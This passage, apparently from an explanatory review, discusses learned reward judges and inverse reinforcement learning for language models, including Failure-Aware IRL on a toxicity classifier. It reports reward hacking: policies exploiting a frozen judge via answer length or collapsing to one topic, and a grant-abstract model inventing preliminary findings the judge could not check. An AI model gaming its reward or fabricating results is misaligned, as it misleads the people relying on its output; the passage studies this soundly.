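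Another model compared each policy's answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, it rated the policy's answers better 86% of the time when the judge was retrained and 58% when it was frozen. With length removed from the judge's features, the figures were 85% and 84%. Freezing the judge was therefore harmful mainly because length was a feature that the policy could easily push to extremes.

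Bou and colleagues saw a stranger failure when they used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge scientific abstracts. They gave the judge a generated abstract and a real one, told it in the prompt that the real ones were biomedical, and rewarded the policy whenever the judge picked the generated abstract as the real one. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and they stayed varied. The two judges also differed in other ways, so the length experiment is a cleaner test of the effect of freezing the judge.

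*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when the judge is retrained alongside the policy, the two can adapt to each other and settle on shared errors. The judge can also stop recognising tricks the policy used earlier, as RARO's critic did. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise keeps earlier answers in the judge's training data to stabilise the reward. Fu and colleagues used much the same method for simulated robots in 2017.

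### Inferring the reward behind a trained model

Researchers can also use IRL to investigate a model after it has been trained. RLHF changes a model's behaviour, but the finished model doesn't show the reward used to train it. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to recover that reward in a case where they already knew it. They trained several small language models to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. They gave each model 20,000 prompts before and after this training.

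The resulting data are preference pairs rather than expert demonstrations. The learning algorithm treats the detoxified model's output as the better one in each pair and searches for a reward function that scores it higher than the original model's output.

Many different reward functions fit most of the pairs. Patel and colleagues' method, Failure-Aware IRL, concentrates on what they call failures, which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or whose two outputs it scores almost equally. A second part of the reward model learns only from these failures, under a stricter requirement. In the maximum-margin version, for example, the preferred output must outscore the other by a larger margin. The method can identify failures from the scores alone or with the help of true toxicity labels.

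They checked the recovered reward in three ways. One was the chance that it scores a randomly chosen preferred output above a randomly chosen other one. Another was its distance from the classifier's true scores after removing differences in scale and offset, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 2. The table gives the results for the maximum-entropy version on the language model Pythia-410M.

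| Method | Correct ranking | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 92.2% | 0.822 |

The paper's text says the version without labels has the smallest distance from the true reward, but its table shows the largest. That version became better at telling the outputs apart while moving further from the true reward. The maximum-margin version without labels also ended up further from it than standard IRL. Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer, and an auditor who had such labels would already know much of what the audit was meant to discover.

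The method's theorem proves that the stricter requirements leave fewer candidate rewards, but not that the true reward is still among them, so it doesn't rule this out. If both outputs in a pair are harmless and the classifier scores them equally, the method treats the near-tie as a failure and pushes the scores apart, although the true reward is the same for both. This may explain why the ranking improved while the distance grew.

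The third check was to retrain an original model on the recovered reward. About 6% of its outputs were then toxic, compared with 9% with the reward from standard IRL and 4% with the true reward. The recovered reward was therefore useful for reducing toxicity. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover only detoxification and may not capture the model's other preferences.

### Convincing answers and human values

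These studies provide good evidence that a reward learned from reference answers can improve a model's answers, at least on tasks where researchers can check them. The evidence that such a reward captures what people value is much weaker, and Bou and colleagues' largest experiment shows that a reward can do one without the other.

They trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only the title. Evaluators who had a biomedical PhD or were studying for one saw each generated abstract beside the real one and had to say which was generated. The evaluators chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before training and 21–37% for three leading commercial models. People could no longer tell the difference, but five language models used as judges still identified the generated abstract in most cases.

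Many later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings. The model was given only a title, so it must have invented these findings. Its reward encouraged this, because real abstracts often cite preliminary results and the judge couldn't check whether these existed. A funder wants results that are true, but the reward captured only how true results are written. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

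RARO's critic doesn't yield a clear statement of values either. It writes out its reasons, but Cai and colleagues could not extract a stable set of standards from them, and they report that the critic may pick very different answers at different points in training. Patel and colleagues did have a definite target, a classifier's toxicity score, but it is far simpler than what any person cares about.

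Inferring values from imperfect human behaviour would still be difficult with better judges. If most people who answer a medical question repeat the same mistake, a judge trained on their answers will tend to reward it.
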